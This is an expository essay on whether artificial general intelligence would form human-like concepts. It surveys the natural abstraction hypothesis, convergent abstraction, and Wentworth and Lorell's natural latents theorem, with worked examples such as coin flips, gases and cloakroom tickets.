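# Would AGI Share Human Concepts? Shared, Shareable and Unrelated Ontologies

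## What would it mean for an AI to share a human ontology?

In AI research, an ontology is the set of concepts or variables an agent uses to model the world. (Philosophers use the same word for the study of what kinds of thing exist.) A person's ontology includes the concepts of chairs, trees, other people, money and promises. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, would also need a model of the world, but it would not necessarily use the same concepts. It might have the concept of a chair, or something close to it, or it might group matter in ways that no human language has a word for. AI safety researchers care about this because they hope to read an AI's reasoning and give it goals, and both are easier if it shares human concepts.

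### Ontology, abstraction and latent variable

A wooden chair contains more than 10^26 atoms, but someone who wants to know whether it will hold a visitor can ignore nearly all of that detail and look at its shape, size and sturdiness. An abstraction is a summary of this kind, which drops most of the detail about a thing and keeps what is useful for predicting other things. In a talk for the Topos Institute, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes abstraction as summarizing the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant "far away". For the chair, far away can mean across the room or next week. The motion of individual atoms in the seat now has no bearing on whether someone can sit there at dinner.

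A latent variable is a quantity in an agent's model that the agent does not observe directly but that explains what it does observe. For example, we see patches of colour and feel a hard edge, and the presence of a chair explains why the patches move together as we walk past and why a fourth leg turns up behind the table. Two agents can agree about every observation and still differ in their latent variables, so good predictions are not enough to show which ontology an agent has. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents*, a mathematical treatment of when concepts match, considers two agents that model the same observations, possibly with completely different latent variables.

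People's concepts differ too. Suppose Alice counts a bar stool as a chair and Bob does not, while Bob counts a beanbag and Alice does not. If either asks the other to fetch a chair, the errand goes well, because they agree about nearly every object in the house that either would call a chair. When they disagree, a sentence of clarification is enough. Variation like this is common. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected similarity ratings and feature judgements for words in two domains. They estimated that at least ten to thirty versions of each concept exist in the population, even for common nouns. They also found a strong tendency for people to believe, wrongly, that others share their own version.

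It would be odd to require an AI's concept of a chair to be identical to the human one, since there is no single human concept. It also isn't obvious how much agreement cooperation needs. *Avoiding Conflict* (2021) argues that speakers can coordinate without agreeing on concepts, and Zaccarini and Masolo, in *Coordination, Semantics and Ontologies*, question whether a shared ontology is necessary or sufficient for coordination. But Alice and Bob can cooperate because the cases they disagree on rarely come up. An AI that acts in situations nobody has met before would run into such cases more often.

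There is also reason to think that the overlap between Alice and Bob is no accident. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, point out that a child learns a new word from a handful of examples, sometimes from one. If the child's visual input were a string of one million bits, and "chair" could mean any way of sorting the possible inputs into chairs and non-chairs, there would be 2^1,000,000 inputs to sort. Each labelled example gives at most one bit of information about the sorting, so the child would need about 2^1,000,000 examples, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Since children manage with far fewer, they must already have a short list of candidate meanings when they encounter the word, and a child's list must resemble an adult's. It is disputed whether an AI's list would resemble it too.

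### Three outcomes

The possibilities divide into three, according to what an AI's builders would have to do to give it human concepts:

- In the shared outcome, the AI forms human concepts by default, with no special effort by its builders.
- In the shareable outcome, the AI forms human concepts only if its builders choose data, architecture or training to bring this about.
- In the unrelated outcome, the AI's concepts do not match human ones, and no practical choice of data or training makes them match robustly.

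According to Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which supports the shared outcome, the world has low-dimensional summaries (ones that take few numbers to write down) that a wide range of minds will learn, and these include most human concepts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger from advanced AI, is near the other end of the range. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth takes him to expect AIs with ontologies "fundamentally alien" to human ones, at least in the places that matter. The concept of a weed illustrates the shareable outcome. A plant is a weed because somebody does not want it there, so a system that learned only from botany and weather records might never draw the distinction, though it probably would if it also learned from gardening manuals.

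The definition of the unrelated outcome depends heavily on the word "robustly". A translation is a mapping that expresses one agent's concepts in terms of another's, and it is robust if it stays correct in new situations. An old puzzle shows how a translation can be perfect in one game but fail when the rules change. Two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, without repeats, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to noughts and crosses, because when the numbers are arranged in a three-by-three magic square, every winning trio is a line. One player can think in sums and the other in lines, and the square lets them translate between the two without error. If the target changes to 16, the player who thinks in sums only has to use a new total, but the player who thinks in lines finds that no line wins any more and that the new winning trios are scattered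 about the board. If diagonals are banned instead, the player who thinks in sums has to remember exceptions, such as that 2, 5 and 8 no longer win together. Playing the original game would not have revealed this difference between their concepts.

The boundary between shareable and unrelated ontologies also depends on what is practical, which can change. A concept that no known training method can teach an AI today might be teachable next year with a better method.

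### Which AIs the claim is about

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different AIs in mind. The broadest claim covers any capable agent, whatever its design, data or goals. A single counterexample would refute it, and one is not hard to imagine. An agent with enough computing power to follow every particle in its surroundings would have no use for summaries, so it might have no concept of a chair or of anything else above the level of particles. Nobody could build such an agent, which is a fair reason to care less about it. Wentworth claims only that "a wide range of cognitive architectures" converge on approximately the same concepts. He doesn't specify the limits of that range, but it presumably includes agents that have limited memory and computing power and live in a world like this one.

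The narrowest claim is about early AGI, the first generally capable systems people build. These will probably learn largely from text people wrote and photographs of things they thought worth photographing.

The answer can differ depending on whether the question is about arbitrary agents or early AGIs. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critique of the natural abstraction hypothesis, argues that when cognitive systems converge on the same abstractions, the cause is almost entirely similarities between the systems themselves. If that is right, the claim about arbitrary agents fails, but an early AGI might well have human concepts anyway, because its training data would make it similar to people in the relevant way. Conversely, a language model with a human-like concept of a chair is poor evidence about a mind that never saw human language, because the model learned from billions of human sentences.

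The shareable outcome makes sense only for an AI whose builders can choose to train it with people in mind. For other agents, such as a machine built by an extraterrestrial civilization, the only question is whether their concepts match human ones by default. Plans for AI safety mostly need an answer about early AGI, but the question about the larger class of agents matters again if early AGIs design successors by their own methods.

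### Four senses of having a concept

Even when we specify which AI we mean, "it has the concept of a diamond" can mean at least four things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

An AI may be able to predict how people use the concept. Given a photograph of a ring, it says what a jeweller would say. If the stone is a fake that would fool the jeweller, the correct prediction is "diamond". Alignment researchers call this kind of system a human simulator. They contrast it with a direct translator, which reports what the system itself has worked out about the stone. An anthropologist can do something similar to a human simulator when she learns which foods a community will call unclean, without classifying her own food that way.

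An AI may represent the concept internally. A representation is a pattern of activity inside a model that encodes an input or a concept. In this sense, the AI has the concept "diamond" if one of these patterns tracks whether the stone really is a carbon crystal with the right structure, even when the jeweller is wrong.

An AI may use a human concept, such as "diamond", in its reasoning. Asked to cut a sheet of glass, it might pick a stone because the stone is a diamond and diamonds are hard. It could also make the same choice by calculating the strength of the stone's atomic bonds, without using the concept "diamond". *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay from the University of Chicago's existential-risk laboratory, distinguishes whether an AI reasons with a concept from whether the concept appears anywhere in its ontology. To tell whether an AI reasons with a concept, one has to identify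 which abstractions produced the answer in a particular piece of planning. An agent can have several ontologies at once, as people do when they use everyday physics to catch a ball and textbook physics to pass an exam.

Finally, an AI may pursue the concept as a goal, for example by acting to increase the number of diamonds or to keep the diamond in the vault. The Chicago essay observes that an agent's goals are specified in terms of its world model, so even a simple machine whose goal is to make paperclips must have paperclips in its model. Pursuing a concept therefore requires representing it, but an AI could represent diamonds without pursuing them, just as a geologist may know everything about diamonds and not want any. *The Plan*, a research agenda built around natural abstraction, separates the two in its 2025 update. Researchers would first look through an AI's internal concepts for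 a good target, then redirect the AI's search towards it. Targeting is the second step, in which researchers make an AI pursue a chosen concept that it already represents.

Goals also raise a problem of stability, because an AI's ontology can change. The Chicago essay distinguishes a change of mind about a particular thing (there is no diamond in this box) from an ontological shift, in which an agent stops believing in a whole class of things. If an AI that guards diamonds adopts a physics without atoms, it needs a new rule for identifying what it is guarding. In the essay's own, more alarming case, an AI has a safety property that refers to human beings and later concludes that human beings do not exist.

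A chatbot that talks about diamonds without making mistakes has shown that it can predict how people use the word. We need further evidence to tell whether it also has the concept in the other senses, and much confusion comes from assuming that it does without that evidence.

### Degrees of match, and differences between concepts

How well two concepts match depends on how much a translation between them loses and how long it has to be. Wentworth and Lorell measured the loss in a small experiment. They ran the same clustering program twice, from different starting points, on a standard dataset of four measurements for each of about 150 iris flowers. The two runs stood in for two minds sorting the same things. Each run's cluster label carried about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing one run's label left about 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other's, so the two sets of clusters agreed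 closely but not completely. Wentworth and Lorell call the experiment a toy. It is an easy case because both runs used the same program and measurements, whereas an AI and a person might not even break the world into the same features.

Translations between concepts also vary in length. Some concepts are identical or nearly so, like Alice's and Bob's concepts of a chair. Others have a short translation, such as converting degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. Some have only a very long one. A complete description of the particles in a room determines whether it contains a chair, but a rule for identifying chairs from particles might fill a library. For a person who has to check it, a translation that long may be little better than none. Other concepts can't be translated at all, because one agent's model lacks the necessary information. For example, a system that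 sees only in black and white can't distinguish a red ball from a green one of the same brightness, however long its description.

The degree of match can also vary from concept to concept, as it does among people. *Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts* (2022) describes a program trained to recognize 28 abstract concepts from the brain activity of all but one of a group of English speakers, then tested on the person left out. It scored 0.74 on average, where guessing would score about 0.5, with 0.94 for subtraction but only 0.58 for equality. Yet a program trained on a person's own brain activity scored 0.80 on equality for that person, which suggests that each speaker had a fairly steady pattern for equality and that the patterns differed between speakers. Brain activity is an indirect sign of what someone means by a word, so these results may overstate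 how much the concepts themselves differ.

Yudkowsky expects such a gradient in AIs, which makes his position less absolute than Wentworth's summary suggests. In a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he writes that he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because there the AI is just predicting the natural world. He expects a worse match for concepts about actions and what one can do with things. He thinks the largest differences will be in concepts that involve facts about the thinker. For example, an AI might have no notion of "easy to understand", because easiness is not in the environment and the AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort.

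The Chicago essay argues that concepts of perceptible things, such as dogs and tables, are unlikely to become alien as an AI improves, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people already use. It predicts that the concepts of fundamental physics and mathematics will diverge, since people themselves keep replacing these. Physics has changed beyond recognition since the ancient Greeks, while the concept of a dog has hardly changed. This seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's view, which puts electrons among the concepts an AI would share. The two views are compatible if they concern different stages. An AI about as capable as a good physicist has every reason to use the concept of an electron, since it is the best anyone has found for the job, but a far more capable AI may find a better one to replace it.

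## Why might any capable learner arrive at human concepts?

The world is far larger than any brain or computer, so even an AI that replaced the concept of an electron with a better one would have to leave out most of what there is to know. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world itself largely determines what is worth keeping.

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims:

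- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. For instance, AI systems might all converge on one set of summaries while people, because of their peculiar history, use another.

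### Why detail washes out

The standard example is a gas. A four-litre flask of hydrogen at room temperature and ordinary pressure holds about 10^23 molecules. *What is Entropy?*, a short introduction to the physics of information, explains why such a gas has an entropy of about 23 bits per molecule. Entropy here means the information we don't have but could in principle learn, so someone who knows only the temperature and pressure lacks the answers to more than 2 × 10^24 yes-or-no questions about the gas. An engineer needs none of those answers to calculate the pressure P from the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where V is the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant.

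The engineer can ignore the missing detail because it soon stops having any predictable effect. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth explains that if the molecules are modelled as hard balls bouncing around a box without losing energy, each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty about a ball's direction. If the uncertainty about its position also doubled each time, 30 collisions would increase it from one nanometre to about a metre, which is wider than the flask. Each molecule in ordinary air collides billions of times a second.

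Suppose the state of a chaotic system is a single number, and our predictions lose one binary digit of accuracy with each step. To predict the first ten digits one step ahead, we need the first eleven today. To predict ten digits a hundred steps ahead, we need 110, which means measuring the present state to about one part in 10^33.

Collisions pass energy from one ball to another but leave the total unchanged. They don't change the number of balls or the size of the box either, so measurements of these quantities stay useful. *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator* concludes that even a superintelligence would track the same conserved quantities as a human scientist and make the same predictions, provided the hard-ball model fits the gas. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because no realistic measurement could supply the missing digits. (In the terms of Wentworth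 and Lorell, the average energy is a natural latent between the states of the gas at different times.)

Noise similarly hides most of the detail in other objects, leaving only a few variables useful for prediction. A gear contains a huge number of rattling atoms, but we need only its angle of rotation to predict the rest of the gearbox. A water bottle's position and orientation can be described with six numbers, plus a few more if the lid moves. The speed of a sled could in principle depend on the phase of the moon or a curse on the hill, but people who control about a dozen variables get a consistent speed. Wentworth argues that a small set of variables must be enough fairly often for science to work at all. A commenter on his post names the social sciences as an exception. This exception is important because promises and values are among the things the social sciences study.

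Wentworth also ran a computer test in which he generated a random network of variables, each influenced by its neighbours, and measured how much two distant regions of 110 variables had in common. According to a summary in the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, they shared between three and ten dimensions, depending on how one counts. This supports abstractability, but only for one simple kind of network. It doesn't test human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for the regions of a random network.

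The general case has gaps too. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review and critique of Wentworth's research, finds that his theorems don't show that the summaries are small, so the support for that claim comes mostly from examples. The review also points out that "far away" can't mean infinitely far. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out information about the speed long before that information could matter in another galaxy. Two agents that care about different distances may therefore need different summaries of the same gear. Wentworth also says in the AXRP interview that his framework handles mathematical concepts badly, even though they seem clearly natural to him.

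### Why different minds might keep the same summaries

Even if a good summary exists, some minds may not use it. Wentworth gives the example of an agent that encrypts everything it perceives, does all its thinking on the encrypted data and decrypts only its decisions. It could behave perfectly while its internal states looked like noise. An argument for convergence therefore has to appeal to pressures other than good performance.

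One such pressure is that computation uses energy and memory, which favours short descriptions. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026 that is otherwise more cautious than Wentworth, illustrates this argument with an apple. A description of the apple atom by atom would have about 10^25 degrees of freedom (numbers that could vary). But the atoms hold together, and the laws of physics are the same wherever the apple is and whichever way it faces, so a few variables such as position and momentum are often enough. Arithmetic also saves memory, since someone who knows that 3 + 2 = 5 doesn't have to learn it separately for apples, sheep and coins. Categories save memory too, because storing what apples have in common, plus how each one differs, takes less space than storing every apple in full. The essay predicts that concepts as basic as bodies in space will appear in animal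 brains, human brains, vision models and even video codecs, the programs that compress films.

Different agents also need to predict many of the same things. A mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not the movement of each hair, which never affects the mouse in any way it could foresee. An animal following the cat or a person trying to catch it would also need the cat's position and direction. Wentworth extends the argument from prediction to action. He argues that an agent that wants to change something far away can do so only through quantities whose effects travel that far. If he is right, agents with very different goals still have reason to share many concepts.

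The encrypting agent remains a possible counterexample, but Wentworth argues that evolution and AI training are unlikely to produce it. He expects both to favour solutions that keep working when the data or the system's internal settings change a little. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, mentions a consistent finding that neural networks can memorize images made of random pixels with random labels, but take longer than with real images. Arbitrary categories seem to be harder for them to learn, although training time is indirect evidence about concepts. The 2023 review found no theorem showing that selection pressures lead to shared abstractions. It reports Wentworth's guess that the claim applies to "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which would include both brains and neural networks.

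### One natural concept or several useful ones?

The reader who raised the social sciences also distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. In the useful-abstraction version, small summaries are enough for good predictions, but a subject may have several good ones. In the unique-abstraction version, a subject has only one natural summary, which any capable learner who studies it will find. The reader accepted only the useful version, arguing that rival schools within a single science seem to disprove the unique one.

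Traditional Polynesian and Western sailors used very different concepts to navigate, even though both had human brains and crossed the same kind of sea. On a voyage between two islands, the Polynesian navigator imagines a third and tracks its bearing against the stars. The third island is sometimes entirely imaginary, so it can't be an emergency refuge, as some anthropologists thought. The navigators also had trouble understanding the bird's-eye maps that Western sailors use.

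The unique version would support the shared outcome for almost any agent with enough data and a reason to care about the subject. The useful version supports less, because an AI might forecast the weather very well with concepts no meteorologist has. The commenter was still optimistic, because builders could have an AI learn a wide range of useful abstractions and then look for the human ones among them. This would be the shareable outcome, but only if the range were small enough to search. If every human concept had thousands of near-copies that were just as useful, the builders might pick the wrong one, and the useful version would be compatible with the unrelated outcome.

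Wentworth's position lies between the two versions. He accepts that needs and experience affect which concepts an agent uses: people on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, and an alien that cares about nothing on Earth's surface probably has no concept of trees. But he thinks agents choose from a menu that the world fixes, and that the items on it are distinct. An agent may have or lack the concept of a tree, but there is no natural concept that is only slightly different from "tree". Similarly, an agent might track a gear's speed, its temperature or both, but it would have no use for the speed plus twice the temperature. *Natural Abstractions* adds that general-purpose minds can learn any concept on the menu once they need it, as the islanders would if it snowed. An exception would be a concept too complex for a human brain to hold.

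One objection is that concepts should vary smoothly. If we pick the best hundred colours for transmitting a picture of a dog and then alter the picture slightly, the best colours should shift slightly too. Wentworth replies that such small shifts do little harm. Given a scatter of points in six clumps, different clustering programs may draw the edges differently, and some may merge the clumps into three groups or two, but they don't produce a continuous range of groupings in between. This is convincing where the data fall into clumps, but people already disagree with one another where they don't. *Convergence of abstractions*, a short overview of the subject, contrasts "cat" and "pain", which people tend to share, with the border between blue and green and with what "freedom" means in a given case. According to the 2023 review, none of the theorems show that natural abstractions are distinct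 in Wentworth's sense.

Even a clearly distinct kind of animal can belong to two natural groups. Old texts class whales as fish, which Wentworth doesn't consider a simple mistake, because whales are shaped like fish. Biologists now group whales with mammals because they mostly study genes and metabolism, and the mammal group predicts far more about those. An agent interested only in how animals move through water would have less reason to reclassify them.

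### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

Sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs, a group of extinct marine reptiles, look alike although their ancestors were very different. Each needed to swim fast without wasting energy, and the physics of water favoured the same shape. Biologists call this convergent evolution. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes that minds come to share concepts in the same way when they have similar data, pressures and tasks, and a limited range of possible solutions.

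The analogy also shows why convergence can fail. The shark's shape depends on having a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same sea without one, and their shapes are very different. A concept may likewise depend on a feature of the learner that other learners lack, or on simpler concepts the learner acquired earlier.

Wentworth's hypothesis is that the world itself contains small summaries of what matters at a distance. The convergent abstraction hypothesis is a weaker claim about what happens to learners under shared pressures. The essay grants that the world sometimes supplies the summary, as it does for a gas, but argues that convergence among similar systems doesn't by itself show that the concept belongs to the world rather than to systems of that kind. Agreement between very different learners would be stronger evidence for Wentworth's hypothesis.

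How much convergence to expect depends on how much of their environment the learners share. The essay distinguishes four levels and illustrates them with aliens who land on Earth. The levels give different answers for an arbitrary agent and for an early AGI:

| What the learner shares with people | Concepts to expect | Arbitrary agent | Early AGI trained on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laws of physics | Arithmetic, geometry, approximate objects, cause and effect | Likely | Likely |
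| A similar scale (around a metre, a second, a kilogram) and similar surroundings | Solids, liquids, containers, paths, tools, obstacles | Only if it acts at that scale | Likely, through people's descriptions |
| Similar senses | Concepts tied to sight, such as colours | Only if it has such senses | Partly, through descriptions or images |
| Human data | Apples, chairs, money, smiles, promises | Only if it studies Earth or its people | Likely |

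Concepts that agree on ordinary cases may still differ elsewhere. An image classifier and a person will both call a photograph of an apple an apple, but someone can change the pixels so slightly that the person barely notices and the classifier confidently labels it a toaster. The two can also diverge without any hostile intent, when someone searches for the image that the classifier rates as most apple-like. Training a classifier on several resolutions at once brings its concepts closer to human ones, which suggests that the mismatch was partly due to the design. The essay concludes that convergence can be real and useful but still "contingent and fragile", because it may not survive strong optimization or a change in architecture or training. The author's main worry is that an AI's concept of "good" might be fragile in this way.

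One commenter questions whether the two hypotheses differ. In the commenter's view, the pressures that matter are to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, and almost every learner faces both. If convergence required more than these, it would lose the generality that makes it interesting. The commenter also expects agents with different senses to share many concepts, though each may have some of its own.

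This reply is strong for concepts such as position and number, which help with nearly any prediction. It is weaker for concepts further from physics, for a reason another reader raised in 2021. The best way to compress data depends on what one wants if some of the data must be thrown away, but not if all of it is kept. A juggler and a cook both want to predict what an apple will do, but neither can remember everything about it, so the juggler keeps its weight and the cook its sweetness. No agent can store the world in full, so every agent has to leave something out, and a universal pressure to be efficient can still produce different concepts.

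Another commenter traces the difference between the hypotheses to how one measures similarity. Colours that are close together when described by their red, green and blue components can be further apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness, so which colours form a group depends on the description. If nothing in the world makes one description better than another, two minds might group things alike only because they happen to measure similarity alike. A defender of natural abstraction replied with an example in which dots are drawn from two sources and then distorted until no clumps are visible. The shortest account of the dots still involves two sources, and a learner could recover them without looking for clumps. This reply covers minds that have the same information in different forms, but not minds that have different information, such as one with sonar and one with eyes.

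### Learning from the world and learning from people

An early AGI trained on human text would have two reasons to form the concept of an apple. Apples are compact objects that resemble one another, so the concept helps to predict them. People also write about apples often, so the concept helps to predict the text. The second reason would apply even if the human way of grouping things were arbitrary. One commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post argued similarly that a system that has to predict English captions for photographs must learn to represent the photographs in terms of English concepts, even if other concepts would fit them better.

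Different training data can lead systems to classify whales differently. A system trained only on texts in which whales are fish would group them with fish, while one trained only on genomes would group them with cows. A system trained on both might well learn both groupings and use whichever suited the question.

Some concepts are harder to classify because people's use of them can make them part of the world. A banknote and a number in a bank's computer have almost nothing in common physically, but anyone predicting who will hand over a sack of rice needs the concept of money. Wentworth agrees that a concept can become natural in this way when influential agents use it. Aliens who studied human trade would probably arrive at the concept of money without imitating anyone. The concept of justice may be harder to reach. A commenter suggests that the human concept depends on social instincts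 with a long and accidental evolutionary history, and that a learner therefore couldn't reconstruct it from the general logic of cooperation alone.

Imitation therefore gives an early AGI many more human concepts than physics would, including some that an arbitrary agent would have no reason to form. But the system has reason to keep them only as long as it has to predict or deal with people. If a later system learned mainly by trial and error in a factory without workers, the concepts of temperature and pressure would be as useful as before, but the concept of a promise would no longer help it predict anything.

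## When can one agent's concepts be translated into another's?

Limited memory and similar tasks make it likely, but not certain, that different learners will form some of the same concepts. In September 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published conditions that guarantee it. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have studied the same environment until they make exactly the same predictions about it. Each has built a separate model with its own latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask what conditions one of Alice's latent variables must meet for its value to follow from Bob's latent variables, whatever those are.

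### Why equal predictions are not enough

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularized the point that two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions with very different internal structures. The same problem arises in factor analysis, a statistical method that explains the correlations among many measurements by a few hidden factors. Suppose a questionnaire has ten items about sleep and ten about mood, with one hidden factor behind each set. VanderWeele and Batty (2023), in *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects*, show that if one factor affects the other over time, then in many settings a single factor will be enough to explain the correlations among all twenty items. A researcher who believes in one factor and a researcher who believes in two can then fit a single round of answers equally well. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent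 Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, argues that some indefiniteness in recovering the factors remains even when their number is known.

An agent can also easily construct a strange latent variable in any environment. Suppose Alice and Bob both predict the weather in two neighbouring towns. Alice explains the similarity between the towns' weather with a regional pressure system. Bob's latent variable is the complete weather in the first town. Once he knows that, looking at the first town again can't help him predict the second, so his model accounts for the connection as fully as Alice's does. His predictions are as good as hers, although he has no concept of a pressure system.

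### Mediation and redundancy

A cloakroom ticket has two halves with the same number on each. The attendant pins one half to the coat and the owner keeps the other, and each half then collects its own creases and stains. X1 is everything observable about the coat's half, and X2 is everything observable about the owner's half. The number is a natural latent because it meets two conditions.

Mediation means that the two parts are independent once we know the latent variable. If A is the latent variable, then

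P[X1, X2 | A] = P[X1 | A] × P[X2 | A].

Someone who already knows the ticket's number learns nothing about the owner's half by looking at the coat's half. The last digit alone would not meet this condition, because the coat's half would still help predict the other digits on the owner's half.

Redundancy means that either part is enough to work out the latent variable. In symbols, there are functions f and g such that

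A = f(X1) = g(X2) with probability 1.

For the ticket, both functions return the number. The number together with a coffee stain on the owner's half would fail this condition, because nobody could learn about the stain from the coat's half.

Mediation therefore rules out latent variables with too little information, and redundancy rules out those with too much. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains everything the parts have in common, and also the largest that we can work out from each part separately. An exact natural latent exists only if the parts share some quantity perfectly and are otherwise unrelated, which is rare outside invented examples. But many physical systems come close. Two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature and pressure, which we can estimate very precisely from either region, and the motions of their molecules are otherwise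 almost unrelated.

### The theorem and its proof

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob divide what they observe into the same two parts, X1 and X2, and make the same predictions about both parts, though they may disagree about the rest of the world. They also assume that each agent's latent variable satisfies mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy, and is therefore a natural latent.

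The exact case has a short proof. Suppose Alice's latent variable, A, equals both f(X1) and g(X2), and X1 and X2 are independent given Bob's latent variable, B. Fix one value of B, and let q be the probability, given that value, that f(X1) equals some number a. Since f(X1) and g(X2) are always equal, q is also the probability that g(X2) equals a, and the probability that both do. But X1 and X2 are independent given B, so the probability that both equal a is q × q. Hence q = q², so q is 0 or 1. A therefore has only one possible value for each value of B, so it is a function of B.

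The proof of the converse uses the trick with the two towns. Bob can use X1 as his latent variable, since X1 always satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent variable is a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X1. Bob could also have used X2, so Alice's variable must be a function of X2 too. These two requirements together are redundancy.

If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, the theorem requires Alice to check that her own concept is a natural latent, but she doesn't have to know how the AI was built or what its concepts are. In this respect the theorem covers the arbitrary agent as well as early AGI. If Bob's latent variable is also natural, the two variables are functions of each other, and the agents have the same concept under different names. Otherwise the translation may work in only one direction. For example, an agent that tracks every molecule can calculate the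 temperature, but nobody can calculate the state of every molecule from the temperature.

The converse shows only that, without redundancy, translation can't be guaranteed for every possible Bob, including one who uses half the data as his latent variable. An AI developer would probably know enough about the system to rule out some of these Bobs. A human concept that isn't a natural latent might therefore still translate well into the concepts of every AI that anyone is likely to build, but this theorem can't establish that.

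### Two batches of coin flips

Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability p, and every value of p from 0 to 1 initially seems equally likely. X1 is the first 1,000 flips and X2 is the next 1,000. Alice's latent variable is p, which satisfies mediation exactly because someone who knew p could learn nothing more about X2 from X1.

It also comes close to satisfying redundancy. The share of heads in a batch estimates p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/1000), which is largest for a fair coin, at about 0.016. Either batch therefore estimates p to within about 0.03 about 95% of the time. If Bob's latent variable is just a list of the first 1,000 results, p appears nowhere in his model, but Alice can recover it with the same accuracy by counting the heads on his list.

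If each batch has only two flips, the standard error for a fair coin rises to about 0.35. After two heads, there is still a one in eight chance that the coin favours tails. The next two flips will both be heads with probability 0.6, one of each with probability 0.3, and both tails with probability 0.1. Mediation still holds exactly, but redundancy fails. The translation also fails, because Alice can't work out p from two results. In Wentworth and Lorell's version of this failure, each part is a single flip, and there is no good approximate natural latent.

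The two cases involve the same coin and the same concept of its bias, but differ in how much evidence about the bias each part of the world contains. A concept is safest to translate if many separate places each contain enough evidence to settle its value. A concept that people piece together from scattered evidence may be just as useful to them, but it isn't guaranteed to translate.

### How much error the theorem allows

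Even two batches of 1,000 flips don't satisfy redundancy exactly, since a fair coin could land heads throughout one batch and tails throughout the next. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem allows for errors in both conditions, which they measure in bits. The error in redundancy is the uncertainty about the latent variable that remains after we see one part. The error in mediation is the information that the parts still share after we know the latent variable. If a variable B satisfies mediation with an error of m bits, and a variable A satisfies redundancy with an error of r bits, then someone who knows B has at most m + 2r bits of uncertainty about A.

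They apply this to the question of whether heads or tails was more common in the first 1,000 flips. Someone who has seen only the second 1,000 has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer, averaged over all possible coins. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins with p within about 0.03 of one half, for which either side could plausibly have been more common. Since p satisfies mediation exactly, knowing p must leave at most 2 × 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer, or about 0.12.

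The bound grows with the number of parts, so it is usually better to group the 2,000 flips into two large batches than to treat each flip as a separate part.

These errors are averages, so a small error under today's conditions doesn't show that a translation is robust. Suppose two agents' versions of a yes-or-no concept agree except in one situation in a million, where they are unrelated. The error is then only about a hundred-thousandth of a bit, but if an AI later makes such situations common, the translation will fail often.

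A further difficulty is that when the agents' predictions are only approximately equal, apparently small differences between them can cause large failures in the theorems. Wentworth's *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls this the "tiny mixtures" problem. Suppose Alice believes that two computer files, each 100 million bits long, contain unrelated random digits. Bob agrees, except that he gives a one-in-a-million chance that one file is a copy of the other. They expect the same thing in nearly every case. Alice needs no latent variable to connect the files, because she thinks they share no information. For Bob, the files have a one-in-a-million chance of sharing 100 million bits, which averages to 100 bits, so leaving out the latent variable gives his model a mediation error of about 100 bits.

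Alice and Bob could settle this disagreement by comparing the files. Many such disagreements would be harder to settle, because the unlikely possibility might be one that neither agent can test. A repair proposed in the discussion of Wentworth's post assumes that both agents start with a universal prior, which assigns initial probabilities to everything a computer program could generate, with shorter programs more probable. If the agents use different programming languages, the difference between their priors, in bits, is added to the error. This avoids the tiny mixtures problem, but no real agent can calculate a universal prior exactly, and it is unclear how closely the starting assumptions of people or neural networks resemble one.

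### Latent variables with noise in them

Wentworth and Lorell originally used a weaker form of redundancy. It requires only that once we have seen one part, we learn nothing more about the latent variable from the other part, though we may still be uncertain of its value. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a post from August 2025, gave an example in which your bathroom mirror is clear whenever the room is cold enough to give you goose pimples, and foggy otherwise. After looking at the mirror, you learn nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but you still don't know exactly what it is. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent between mirror and skin, while "cold or not" is a deterministic one, because you can determine it from either the mirror or your skin alone.

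If Alice's latent variable is only stochastic, she can use Bob's to generate a value with the right probabilities, but that value may differ from the actual one. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that this limitation rarely matters, because wherever there is a stochastic natural latent there should also be a deterministic one that is nearly as good. This is easy to prove if the conditions hold exactly. For the approximate case, they offered a prize in *$500 Bounty Problem* in April 2025 and published their own proof four months later.

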